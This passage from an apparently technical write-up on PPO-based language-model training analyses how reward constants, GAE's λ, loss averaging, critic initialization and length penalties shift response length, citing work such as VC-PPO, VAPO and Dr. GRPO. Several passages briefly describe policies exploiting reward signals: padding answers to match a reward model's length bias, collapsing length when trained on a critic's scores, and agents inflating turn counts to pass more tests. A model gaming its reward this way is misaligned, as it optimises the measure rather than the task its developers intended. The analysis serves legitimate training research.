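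Suppose the SFT model gives two answers equal probability, the reward model scores them 0.3 and −0.2, and β is 0.5. The best policy prefers the first answer by exp(0.5/0.5), or 2.7 to 1. Adding 1 to both scores, making them 1.3 and 0.8, leaves these odds unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the best policy. But it raises a policy's average reward, so the height of a reward curve means little by itself.

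### A constant for finishing

Huang and colleagues use a constant of this kind when they give −1 to summaries without an EOS token. It replaces the reward model's score, which Lambert warns can become unpredictable when answers are regularly truncated.

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same technique with a different algorithm. The algorithm has no critic. It samples two answers to a prompt and fits the change in their relative probability to the difference between their rewards. A summary longer than 53 tokens gets −1, and a chat answer longer than 1,024 tokens gets −4.

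Adding a constant to the reward model's scores changes the objective if answers that run over the length limit still get a fixed −4. If one chat answer finishes and scores 2 while the other runs over, REBEL trains on the difference between their rewards, 2 − (−4) = 6. Adding 1 to only the reward model's scores raises the difference to 7, while adding 1 to both rewards leaves it at 6. Because REBEL uses only the difference, a bonus of 1 for finishing is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for not finishing.

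Early in training, finished answers may not score above the fixed penalty. In the work of Huang and colleagues, reference summaries averaged 0, but the printed examples include two finished summaries from a 1-billion-parameter SFT model that a larger reward model scored at −3.4 and −4.0. A penalty of −1 is higher than both scores, so it would reward the policy for never stopping. After PPO, the summaries of the same two posts scored 2.9 and 1.3, so the penalty would no longer have this effect.

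A penalty at the limit has little effect on the length of ordinary answers. In the chat experiments, a 1,000-token answer gets no penalty and a 1,025-token answer gets the full −4. The limit matters more in summarization, where the 53-token limit is also the length of the longest reference summary.

### A constant for every token

Adding a constant c to the reward at every token adds cT to the total reward of a T-token answer, so it acts as a length bonus if c is positive and a length penalty if c is negative. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) shows how sensitive training can be to this constant. Its model has about 2 million parameters and recommends products or films instead of writing text. It generates a path of up to 10 items meant to lead a user's taste towards a chosen target.

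Each extra item raised the reward slightly on average. Within a few hundred updates, the paths had grown to the maximum length and become nearly identical. Hou and colleagues point out that any score for a whole sequence can be split into the amounts by which each step raised or lowered it. If the average step raises the score, the policy can increase its score by adding steps. A reward model with a length bias creates the same incentive.

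Hou and colleagues then tried subtracting a fixed penalty for each item, measured in standard deviations of the step reward. With a penalty near 0, the paths still grew to about 10 items. A penalty of 0.6 made the length swing from epoch to epoch, 0.8 cut the paths to about one item, and 1.0 left them almost empty. They concluded that the workable range was too narrow to find by hand. Their own method subtracts the measured average reward per step, so an extra step adds no reward on average.

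### How GAE turns a shared constant into pressure on length

To see how a constant for every answer can affect length, suppose the critic predicts the same value v at every point in an answer. Let γ be 1 and ignore the KL penalty. Every temporal-difference error is then 0 except the last, which is r − v, the amount by which the reward exceeds the forecast. GAE gives a token k places before the end an advantage of λᵏ(r − v). The average over an answer of T tokens is

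(r − v)(1 + λ + … + λᵀ⁻¹) / T = (r − v)(1 − λᵀ) / (T(1 − λ)).

With λ = 0.95, the averages are:

| | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| r − v = +1 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| r − v = −1 | −0.37 | −0.10 |

Short answers have a higher average advantage than long ones when rewards are above the critic's predictions, but long answers have a less negative average advantage when rewards are below them.

The average alone doesn't show that the policy will change, because PPO adjusts token probabilities and doesn't choose T directly. To see the effect on behaviour, suppose the policy has finished a sentence and can either stop or write 20 more tokens and then stop, for the same reward. If it stops, the EOS token gets all of r − v, whereas if it continues, the first new token gets 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 of r − v.

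When r − v is +1, both choices receive a positive push, but stopping receives the larger one and becomes more likely, since the probabilities must sum to 1. When r − v is −1, stopping receives the larger negative push and becomes less likely. In effect, λ discounts the final reward by 5% for every token of delay, even though γ is 1. At λ = 1, both choices receive the same push, so a constant adds noise without favouring either.

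If a 50-token answer and a 200-token answer both earn a reward of −0.2 and the critic predicts 0, their average advantages are −0.07 and −0.02, so training favours the longer answer. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the ranking of the answers or the ideal policy. But both answers now earn 0.8, and their average advantages become 0.30 and 0.08, so training favours the shorter one.

Developers can shift the reward without meaning to. Lambert describes a common form of normalization that maps all scores to between 0 and 1. If the critic's predictions start near 0, almost every answer then scores higher than the critic predicts. Centring the scores on 0 doesn't guarantee that they match the critic's initial predictions, because those may not be near 0. Huang and colleagues initialized their critic from the reward model, whose outputs at tokens other than EOS were almost always negative.

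### When the effect disappears

The constant stops affecting training once the critic has learned it, because if the reward and the critic's predictions both rise by c, every temporal-difference error stays the same. Training the critic before the policy, which the next section covers, therefore removes the effect from the start. Without that step, answer length can drift while the critic is still learning the constant. Nothing directly reverses the drift afterward, although the KL penalty and real differences in reward may pull the policy back.

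Group baselines remove the constant immediately, because adding 1 to every score also adds 1 to the average they subtract. REBEL removes it too, because it uses differences between rewards. Centring the rewards themselves also works, as Zheng and colleagues do in their version of PPO. They normalize each batch of rewards with a running mean and variance, so a constant drops out once those statistics reflect it.

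Whitening the advantages is less effective because it acts after GAE has spread the constant unevenly over the tokens. In the stop-or-continue example, the advantages were 1 for stopping and 0.36 for continuing. Subtracting the batch mean lowers both equally, so the gap of 0.64 remains. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small constant. If every answer earned the same reward and the critic predicted 0 everywhere, constants of 0.1 and 10 would produce identical whitened advantages. Subtracting the mean removes the constant only at λ = 1, where a flat critic gives every token the same share.

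### Averaging over answers or over tokens

An implementation of PPO also has to combine answers of different lengths into one loss. Per-answer averaging takes the mean over each answer's tokens and then the mean over answers. Per-token averaging pools all the tokens in the batch and gives each the same weight.

With per-answer averaging, each token in a 200-token answer counts a quarter as much as a token in a 50-token answer. The total weight of an answer is its average advantage, which in the table is 0.37 for the short answer and 0.10 for the long one. With per-token averaging, the total weight is the sum of the answer's advantages, which is almost the same for the short answer (18.5) and the long one (20.0). Under both methods, λ still biases each decision to stop or continue.

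Per-answer averaging also creates a length effect, even at λ = 1. For a single update on fresh answers with a flat critic, dividing by the length T has the same expected effect as replacing r − v with (r − v)/T. If r − v is +1, this gives 0.02 for a 50-token answer and 0.005 for a 200-token answer, which favours the short one. If r − v is −1, the long answer is favoured because its penalty is smaller.

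This concern arises in practice. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that all the open-source PPO implementations they examined divided the loss by response length, although PPO's objective does not include that division.

### A constant reward on unsolvable problems

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) use a version of this argument in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* to explain why reasoning models write such long chains of thought, the working before their answers. These models learn mostly from checks on the final answer rather than from preferences.

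Their theorem covers a T-token answer with a single reward r at the end, γ = 1, and a forecast of 0 after the last token. Let R be r minus the critic's last forecast before the end. The theorem assumes that R has the same sign as r, and that no earlier temporal-difference error is larger than ε in size. The average PPO loss is then proportional to

−R / (T(1 − λ)) + O(ε / (1 − λ)) if λ < 1, and

−R + O(εT / 2) if λ = 1.

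For λ < 1, the leading term is the negative of the average advantage from the flat-critic example, because PPO minimizes a loss. This term leaves out λᵀ, which is tiny for long answers. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer answers when rewards are negative and shorter answers when rewards are positive.

Both assumptions are demanding. At λ = 0.95, the leading term has magnitude 20|R|/T and the error can be as large as 20ε, so the theorem guarantees the sign of the loss only if ε is less than |R|/T. In a 10,000-token chain of thought, the critic's forecast would have to change by less than 0.0001 × |R| per token. This is the worst case, and errors in different directions may cancel. The assumption about signs requires the critic to lag behind the reward. Fatemi and colleagues argue that it does, because it starts near 0 and a penalty on changing its forecasts slows its updates.

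Their PPO reward was +1 for a correct answer in the required box, −0.5 for a wrong answer in a box, and −1 for no boxed answer. For the main test, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on four olympiad problems it had failed to solve in many attempts. Every answer earned −0.5, so the reward did not favor any answer over another. The answers still grew longer, within a 20,000-token limit, and the loss fell as they grew.

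This is close to a pure test of a constant reward, and the result went in the predicted direction. However, the test used one small model and four problems, with no matching run where every answer earned a positive constant. The falling loss is also weak evidence about why the answers got longer, because the formula divides by T, which gives a longer answer with a negative R a smaller loss whatever made it longer.

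Fatemi and colleagues also trained the model on the same four problems with GRPO. All the answers in a group earned the same reward, so every advantage was 0 and only the KL term remained. The answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short answers have a smaller KL penalty. The difference from PPO fits the derivation, since subtracting a group baseline removes the constant that PPO's critic had not accounted for.

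Setting λ to 1 did not solve the problem in practice. In a PPO run with the same constant reward of −0.5, the critic's training targets grew exponentially from about step 100. Fatemi and colleagues recommend keeping λ below 1 because errors in the critic's forecasts otherwise add up over the whole answer.

### A second phase on solvable problems

If negative rewards lengthen answers, training on problems that the model sometimes solves should shorten them. Fatemi and colleagues tested this by giving two reasoning models a second phase of PPO, lasting fewer than 60 training steps, on eight problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset. The table shows accuracy and average length in tokens before and after this second phase.

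| | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B length | 7B accuracy | 7B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, response length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on all three mathematics benchmarks for both models, although the paper describes it as preserved or improved. Average accuracy rose only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and engineering questions. The drops are small, and AIME has only 30 problems, but the researchers picked checkpoints that gave short answers at reasonable accuracy, which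 makes the trade-off look somewhat better than it might in a fresh run.

The shortening may have little to do with GAE. Before this training, the smaller model's correct answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens and its incorrect ones 11,519, so any method that makes correct answers more likely would probably shorten the average. Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The researchers trained on three sets of four AIME problems, which the model initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Answers became shorter as accuracy rose on every set, with both PPO and GRPO. GRPO has no critic and no λ, so GAE can't have caused the shortening there.

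### The dispute over GRPO's length normalization

That cause could be GRPO's per-answer averaging. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by length biases GRPO towards short correct answers and long incorrect ones. In a group with one correct answer of 100 tokens and one incorrect answer of 400, the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by length gives each token of the correct answer a weight of 1/100 and each token of the incorrect answer a weight of −1/400, so training discourages each incorrect token only a quarter as strongly as it encourages each correct one. This could explain part of the steady growth in length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which many people had attributed to better reasoning.

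Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, which weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. *λ-GRPO* (2025) compares the three methods and explains that DAPO, another variant, uses per-token averaging.

Fatemi and colleagues agree about the direction of the bias but reject this explanation. They object that a longer answer adds terms to the numerator as well as increasing the denominator. They instead offer a theorem about the EOS token. If an answer has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of its EOS token reduces the loss, which encourages longer answers. If the advantage is positive, raising that probability reduces the loss.

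The objection is right about the value of the loss. On fresh answers every probability ratio is 1, so the average of T equal terms is the advantage, whatever T is. But training follows the gradient, and each token's gradient still contains the factor 1/T. Another theorem in the same paper shows that the shorter of two correct answers generally gets stronger reinforcement at its first token, because the comparison contains the ratio of the two lengths, which would disappear without the division by length.

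The EOS theorem is true but limited, because it holds all the other tokens fixed. In training, a negative advantage also lowers the probability of the tokens that continued the answer at each earlier point. The advantages in a GRPO group also sum to 0, so if correct and incorrect answers were equally long on average, the pushes towards and away from stopping would tend to cancel. Liu and colleagues therefore give the better explanation of what dividing by length does.

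Other work supports the general pattern. In *RL in Name Only* (2025), a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) links the bias to difficulty, and argues that hard training problems push length up until the model can solve most of them. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, identifies a side effect on openings shared by several answers. If the two answers in the example began with the same words, the pushes on those words should cancel, but the unequal weights leave a net push of 1/100 − 1/400 = 0.0075.

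The bias doesn't explain every difference between learning from successes and learning from failures. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only positive samples with training on only negative ones, and found the same performance trends after switching to the corrected version of GRPO.

### The missing test in preference training

No published experiment appears to have tested how response length changes in PPO with a preference reward model when the only change is the same constant added to every response's reward. The claim that this constant matters for chat models is based on the derivation and on results from reasoning tasks, where the reward takes only a few fixed values.

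The nearest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tried whitening the rewards before computing advantages. Their code subtracts the mean μ of all the per-token rewards in a minibatch, divides by the standard deviation σ, and adds μ back. A reward of x therefore becomes

x/σ + μ(1 − 1/σ).

The second term is the same at every token, so the procedure adds a small length bonus or penalty. For 50-token summaries that each score 4.5 at the EOS token, ignoring KL penalties, μ is 0.09 and σ is 0.63. Each token then gets an extra −0.053, which adds up to −2.6 over the summary, compared with a rescaled score of 7.1.

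With reward whitening, the models wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often. At equal lengths, the summaries did about as well with whitening as without it. A per-token penalty would produce this shortening, but whitening also rescales the rewards, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. It also can't show what adding a constant once per answer would do.

A simple, direct test would be to add −1, 0 or +1 to every score and train twice with each constant, once with an untrained critic and once with a pretrained one, using the same reward model and SFT model throughout. If the derivation is right, at λ = 0.95 the runs with an untrained critic should give shorter answers for +1 than for −1, at least early in training, and the runs with a pretrained critic should show no difference.

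## Starting and pretraining the critic

An error in the critic's forecasts can change the length of answers even when the reward favours no particular length. The error is usually largest at the start of training, so the critic's starting network matters. Developers either copy the reward model or give the SFT model a new output layer. Many then pretrain the critic on answers from a frozen policy before PPO starts updating that policy.

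### A reward model or an SFT model

The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model. Lambert traces this practice to InstructGPT, and the open Tülu 3 models kept it. The two networks look interchangeable because each reads a prompt and some text and returns a number.

The alternative keeps the SFT model's weights and adds a value head, a final layer that returns one number instead of next-token probabilities. A new value head has random weights, so its first forecasts can lie far outside the range of possible rewards. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic of this kind for a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems where a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The critic's forecasts averaged −5.5 at first and took about 20 training steps to reach the average reward.

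Two teams working on chat models compared the two starting points. The team behind PPO-max, a 2023 recipe for 7-billion-parameter models, found that training converged to similar results with either. The team behind the 2024 model InternLM2 found that a critic started from the reward model had larger errors for the first few iterations of PPO, but after about 20 iterations it had smaller errors and the policy earned higher rewards. They suspect that the reward model already encodes more about what makes an answer good, and that the early errors arise because forecasting an answer's score is a different task from scoring it.

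### Scores for unfinished answers

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) examines the difference between a reward model and a critic. A reward model is trained to score answers only at the EOS token, not at earlier tokens, and it tends to give incomplete text a low score. A critic should predict a high reward after the first half of an excellent answer, but a reward model treats that half as a finished answer with the rest missing.

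Huang and colleagues print a reward model's output at each token of a summary that ends with "leave me alone?". Near the beginning, the outputs lie between about −4.5 and −7. After "leave" the output is still −4.63, and then it climbs quickly. If the critic were an exact copy of this reward model, PPO would compute the following advantages for the last four tokens, ignoring KL penalties:

| Token | Output after the token | Temporal-difference error | Advantage at λ = 0.95 |
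|---|---|---|---|
| me | −3.93 | 0.70 | 4.91 |
| alone | −1.83 | 2.10 | 4.44 |
| ? | 0.24 | 2.07 | 2.46 |
| EOS | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The summary scored only 0.65, but the word "me" gets an advantage of almost 5. Most of that advantage comes from the critic's prediction rising from a level that was far too low. Huang and colleagues saw similarly negative outputs with every policy and reward model they examined, so the mismatch also exists outside long reasoning.

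### How low forecasts shorten answers

Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve competition mathematics problems. They first fine-tuned it on a few dozen examples of long reasoning, then ran PPO with the usual settings, copying the critic from a reward model and setting λ to 0.95. A rule-based checker scored only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. With these settings, the model's output became much shorter and its accuracy fell soon after PPO began.

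The checker had no reason to prefer short answers, so the researchers examined the advantages and found a positive bias that was larger for earlier tokens. Each small rise in the critic's forecast adds to the advantage of the tokens before it, and early tokens have the most rises after them.

The earlier comparison between stopping and continuing also applies when the forecast rises along the way. Stopping receives the whole difference between the reward and the current forecast at once, while continuing receives it in pieces, and λ shrinks the later ones. This gives a general rule:

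- If the critic's forecast is too low, training pushes towards ending early.
- If the forecast is too high, training pushes towards going on.

The rule holds when λ is below 1, both choices earn the same reward, and the forecast moves steadily towards that reward.

The push toward stopping is much stronger in long answers. Suppose the final reward is 0 wherever the answer ends, and the critic's forecast climbs evenly from −5 at the start to 0 at the end. Halfway through, the forecast is −2.5, so stopping there has an advantage of 2.5. Continuing has an advantage of 1.4 in a 50-token answer, but only 0.02 in a 5,000-token answer, because each token raises the forecast by only 0.001.

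Stopping halfway through a proof would usually give a wrong answer, but the checker's penalty is too small to discourage it. Even with a reward of −1, stopping at the same point has an advantage of 1.5. Reasoning models rarely stop mid-argument. More often they choose between answering now and checking the answer first, and the same arithmetic favours answering now.

### Pretraining step by step

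The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, which they call value pretraining, has three steps:

1. Freeze the policy, for example at the SFT model, and keep sampling answers from it. Train the critic to predict each answer's Monte Carlo return, the total reward that actually followed.
2. Continue until the value loss is low and the explained variance is high. (The paper asks for low values of both, but this must be a slip, because higher explained variance means better forecasts.)
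3. Save the critic and load it at the start of every later PPO run.

The value loss is the critic's average squared error. Minimizing it moves the critic's forecast at each point towards the average reward that the frozen policy earns from there on, whether the critic starts too low or too high. If the frozen policy is the SFT model, all KL penalties are 0 and the return is just the final score.

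Explained variance measures how much of the variation in returns the critic accounts for:

explained variance = 1 − Var(return − forecast) / Var(return).

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a critic that forecasts the same value everywhere. It is negative when the errors vary more than the returns. Adding 2 to every forecast leaves it unchanged, because variance doesn't depend on the mean. A critic can therefore have excellent explained variance and still be wrong by a constant, and this kind of error affects response length. The value loss includes this error, so it is the more important of the two measures for controlling length.

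Yuan and colleagues saw the value loss fall quickly at first, which they interpret as the forecasts reaching the right range, and then more slowly as the critic learned which tokens were helpful. To find out how much pretraining was enough, they saved critics after 50, 100 and 150 steps and ran PPO from each for 100 steps. Accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, was 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%, respectively. They concluded that the critic may overfit if pretrained for more than 100 steps. This evidence is weak, because the runs with 100 and 150 steps of pretraining did about equally well on science questions and programming problems.

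### Results in long reasoning

With a pretrained critic, the model's output length no longer collapsed. This is good evidence that the critic had caused the collapse, because the checker still did not score responses by length. The full method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), combines pretraining with separate values of λ for the critic and the policy.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also from ByteDance, builds on this method. It makes seven changes to PPO and then removes them one at a time. The table shows AIME accuracy from both papers.

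| | VC-PPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% | 5% |
| Without critic pretraining | not reported | 11% |
| Without separate values of λ | 29.4% | 33% |
| Full method | 41.9% | 60% |

Removing pretraining lowered VAPO's score by 49 points, more than removing any of the other six changes. The next largest drop was 27 points, from using the same λ for both networks. Yue and colleagues report that answers became drastically shorter under ordinary PPO, with the model answering directly instead of reasoning, and that the same collapse occurred without pretraining. The full method scored 60% to 61% in three separate runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the 49-point drop.

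The VC-PPO figures come from runs with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens. With about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% on AIME, compared with 38.9% for GRPO, which has no critic. The two methods were almost equal on science questions (48.8% and 49.4%) and programming problems (12.8% and 12.6%). Its advantage over GRPO was limited to mathematics, which made up most of the training data.

Li and colleagues instead attribute PPO's failures in long reasoning to making several updates on each batch of answers. Among 74 of their own runs, 23 of the 29 with several updates per batch failed, compared with 8 of the 45 with a single update. All 25 single-update runs with 1,024 answers per batch were stable. The runs also differed in starting model, length limit and reward, so the number of updates may not explain the whole gap.

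The two accounts are compatible because Li and colleagues studied a different kind of failure. They counted a run as failed if the policy's randomness collapsed or grew too much, regardless of response length. Their final recipe also uses λ = 1 and trains the critic alone for the first 30 steps, so its stability doesn't show that an untrained critic is safe at λ = 0.95.

Their work does show that long answers can shrink for other reasons. Before PPO, their SFT model's answers averaged 8,719 tokens across four benchmarks, and 48.5% hit the length limit. After 700 steps of PPO, the answers averaged 3,793 tokens, and 2.3% hit the limit. Average accuracy rose from 35.5% to 40.0%, whereas in VC-PPO's baseline accuracy fell when length collapsed. A policy can get more reward just by learning to finish within the limit, because an answer that hits the limit is rarely correct.

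### A separate λ for the critic

PPO normally uses the same λ to compute the policy's advantages and to set the critic's training targets. At λ = 0.95, the final reward's weight in a target halves with about every 14 tokens of distance from the end of the answer. Thousands of tokens before the end, the target consists almost entirely of the critic's predictions at later tokens. If the critic's initial predictions are too low, training can therefore only correct them slowly, from the end of the answer backwards.

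Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the critic, as they do during pretraining, so that every token's target is the actual return. These targets are noisier, but the critic averages over many of them. For the policy they keep λ below 1 to reduce noise, and they tested four values:

| Policy's λ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy | 34.3% | 41.3% | 41.9% | 29.4% |

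The drop at λ = 1 fits Fatemi and colleagues' warning about that setting. The 29.4% score also appears in VC-PPO's test without separate λ values for the policy and critic, along with identical results on two other measures. Both networks in that test may therefore have used λ = 1. If so, the 12.5-point improvement came from lowering the policy's λ and provides little evidence about the critic's.

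The paper also argues that the policy can use a critic trained with any λ without additional bias. The derivation is convincing for the forecast that PPO subtracts at the current token, because that forecast doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses next. But when the policy's λ is below 1, the advantage also includes forecasts at later tokens, which do depend on that choice. Errors in those forecasts bias the update, which is how the untrained critic caused the collapse, so the separate λ is safe only if the critic is accurate.

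Yue and colleagues also adjust the policy's λ to the length l of each answer:

λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 l).

This gives a λ of 0.95 for a 400-token answer, 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights on the temporal-difference errors then add up to about 5% of the answer's length. With a fixed λ of 0.95, they add up to about 20 for every long answer. Using a fixed λ lowered AIME accuracy from 60% to 45%.

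### A constant with and without pretraining

The rule about low and high forecasts also shows how adding a constant to the reward interacts with the critic. As before, the choice is between stopping and writing 20 more tokens. The reward model gives 0.2 either way, a developer adds −1, 0 or 1 to every reward, and each critic forecasts the same value v at every token.

The table shows the advantage of stopping minus the advantage of continuing. At λ = 0.95, this difference is 0.64 × (r − v), where r includes the constant. When it is positive, the update favours stopping.

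| Critic | Constant −1 | Constant 0 | Constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, forecasts 0 | −0.51 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Untrained, forecasts −3 | 1.41 | 2.05 | 2.69 |
| Pretrained with the constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretrained before the constant was added | −0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

If the critic starts at −3, as a copied reward model might, training favours stopping with all three constants, and the constant changes only how strongly. Predicting whether training favours stopping or continuing therefore requires comparing the rewards with the critic's forecasts, since the sign of the rewards is not enough.

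Pretraining removes the push only if the critic learns from the same reward that PPO will use. If a developer later adds a bonus, a length penalty or a new normalization, the error returns until the critic learns the new reward. A critic saved from an earlier project with a different reward has the same problem.

Existing experiments support both halves of the rule, though unevenly. VC-PPO's baseline is the clearest case of answers getting shorter when the critic's forecasts were too low. The best evidence of answers getting longer when forecasts were too high comes from an experiment by Fatemi and colleagues in which every answer earned −0.5. No published experiment appears to have compared starting critics that were too low, too high and accurate on the same model.

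### Warm-up in practice

Teams used critic pretraining for chat models before anyone connected it with the collapse in reasoning length. In 2023, the PPO-max team recommended it as a replacement for learning-rate warm-up, which starts training with very small updates. They found that critic pretraining stabilized training by improving advantage estimates. The table shows how several teams have done it.

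| | Training before PPO | Critic's learning rate, as a multiple of the policy's |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-max (2023) | Until the value loss was close to 0 | 3.3 |
| Baichuan 2 (2023) | 20 steps | 1 |
| InternLM2 (2024) | 50 iterations | 5 |
| Yuan and colleagues (2025) | 100 steps | 2 |
| Yue and colleagues (2025) | 50 steps | 2 |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | 30 steps | 10 |

Step counts are not directly comparable because batch sizes differ. A higher learning rate helps the critic keep up once the policy starts to change. If rewards rise faster than the critic's predictions, those predictions are again too low, which by the general rule favours shorter answers even after good pretraining. None of these teams measured the size of this effect.

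In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent to do long tasks in a Linux terminal, sometimes with more than 300 tool calls, using a critic of the same size. For the warm-up, they trained a critic and a policy together for one pass through about 14,600 tasks, then kept only the critic. The warm-up tasks had pass-or-fail rewards, while the main run rewarded the number of tests passed, so they had to recalibrate the critic, which took two rounds of new attempts.

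The warmed-up critic's explained variance never fell below 0 and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without a warm-up, explained variance began at −33.6, meaning that the variance of the critic's errors was almost 35 times that of the returns. Explained variance was negative at 30 of that run's 58 logged steps. The two runs also used different tasks and rewards, so warm-up may not account for the whole difference.

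These results are also weak evidence about length, because Yang and colleagues set λ to 1. At that setting, an error in the critic's forecast affects stopping and continuing equally. In the main T1 run, warm-up could make training less noisy, but by the general rule the critic's errors did not bias length, so warm-up had no such bias to remove.

A more accurate critic also didn't guarantee a better policy. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's, and explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11, but the policy's rewards stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks and their tests were limiting the policy, because a critic can't reveal partial progress that the reward doesn't measure.

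### What a pretrained critic still misses

Even a well-trained critic has trouble judging an answer from its beginning. Li and colleagues trained theirs for 800 steps on about 563,000 answers, far longer than any of the warm-ups in the table. They then cut off new answers at various points and measured how often the critic ranked a successful attempt above a failed one at the same problem, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

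| Tokens visible | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rankings | 53% | 48% | 60% | 65% | 84% |

When Li and colleagues pooled attempts at different problems, the critic ranked them correctly 96% of the time after only 256 tokens. It had learned to recognize hard problems, but it could hardly distinguish a promising start from a poor one on the same problem. Differences between problems made up 99.6% of the variation in its forecasts at that point.

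This may not be entirely due to the critic. The first 256 tokens of a solution often restate the problem, and two attempts that begin alike can end differently. Either way, at λ = 0.95, the advantages PPO assigns to early tokens depend almost entirely on how the critic's forecast changes over the next few dozen tokens, and those changes do little to predict which attempt will succeed. Pretraining can remove the systematic push towards short answers, but it can't identify the early steps that make a long solution worthwhile.

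The trained critic also gave lower scores to longer answers. Among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all wrong, the correlation between length and the critic's final score was −0.43. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. It could also be reasonable for a critic that can't fully check the mathematics to score longer answers lower, since they were more often wrong in the data.

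Such a score is easy to exploit when used as a reward, though it does little harm as a forecast. When Li and colleagues trained a policy directly on an earlier critic's scores, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy on their validation problems fell by 17 points.

### Chat models

In measured results, critic pretraining mostly affects length by keeping long mathematical reasoning from getting shorter. For chat models, the PPO-max team reports more stable training, and the InternLM2 team says pretraining keeps the critic's unstable early value estimates from doing damage. Neither team reports an effect on answer length, nor does the Baichuan 2 team. No published test appears to isolate that effect with a preference reward model.

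The limited evidence suggests that the critic's starting point matters less in chat than in mathematical reasoning. In the PPO-max experiments, a policy trained using ordinary PPO with a critic copied from the reward model eventually collapsed into uniformly longer answers. By the general rule, a copied critic should have pushed towards shorter ones, but the reward model's bias towards longer answers probably outweighed that push. The push is also weaker in chat because answers are much shorter, and it may fade within a few dozen steps as the critic learns, whereas a length bias in the reward lasts for the whole run.

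Pretraining does not reduce that bias and may even help the policy learn it, because an accurate critic can give more credit to the token that makes an answer longer. Suppose stopping now earns a reward of 1.0, writing 20 more tokens of padding earns 1.2, and the policy is equally likely to do either. An accurate critic predicts 1.1 before the choice and 1.2 as soon as the padding begins, so the first token of padding has an advantage of 0.1. If the critic predicted 1.1 throughout, the extra reward would reach that token only after 20 steps of discounting, and its advantage would be 0.04.

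Agents can have the same problem. T1's reward counts the tests an agent passes, so the agent has a reason to keep working as long as it might pass another. In experiments with the 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues saw the number of turns grow out of control. They didn't see this in the main run, where they closely monitored turn counts and sequence lengths.

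## Fixed length penalties and target lengths

Developers can counter length bias in the reward directly by adding a length penalty whose formula they choose before training starts.

The policy's incentive to lengthen or shorten an answer depends on how one more token changes the total reward. The table shows how much that token changes each of four length terms, with a target length N of 100 tokens.

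| | 50 → 51 tokens | 110 → 111 | 150 → 151 | 300 → 301 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty: −αL, α = 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Scaled linear penalty: (1 − L/N)σ, σ = 1 | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Threshold penalty: −0.003 per token above N | 0 | −0.003 | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Reference band: full reward within 20% of N | +0.010 | 0 | −0.009 | 0.000 |

The same token also changes the reward model's score. Ignoring the KL penalty, training favours the longer answer if the sum of the two changes is positive.

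### A fixed price per token

The simplest length penalty, which *ODIN* tests, replaces the reward r with r − αL, where L is the number of tokens in the answer. Each token lowers the reward by the same amount, so the total penalty is the same as adding a constant −α at every token.

Singhal and colleagues had earlier used a scaled version:

R′ = R + (1 − L/N)σ,

where σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch. This is also a straight line, with a price of σ/N per token. Because the price includes σ, it doubles if a reward model's scores are twice as spread out. They set N near the SFT model's average length, at 50 tokens for RLCD, 100 for WebGPT and 200 for Stack, so the term averages roughly zero at the start of training.

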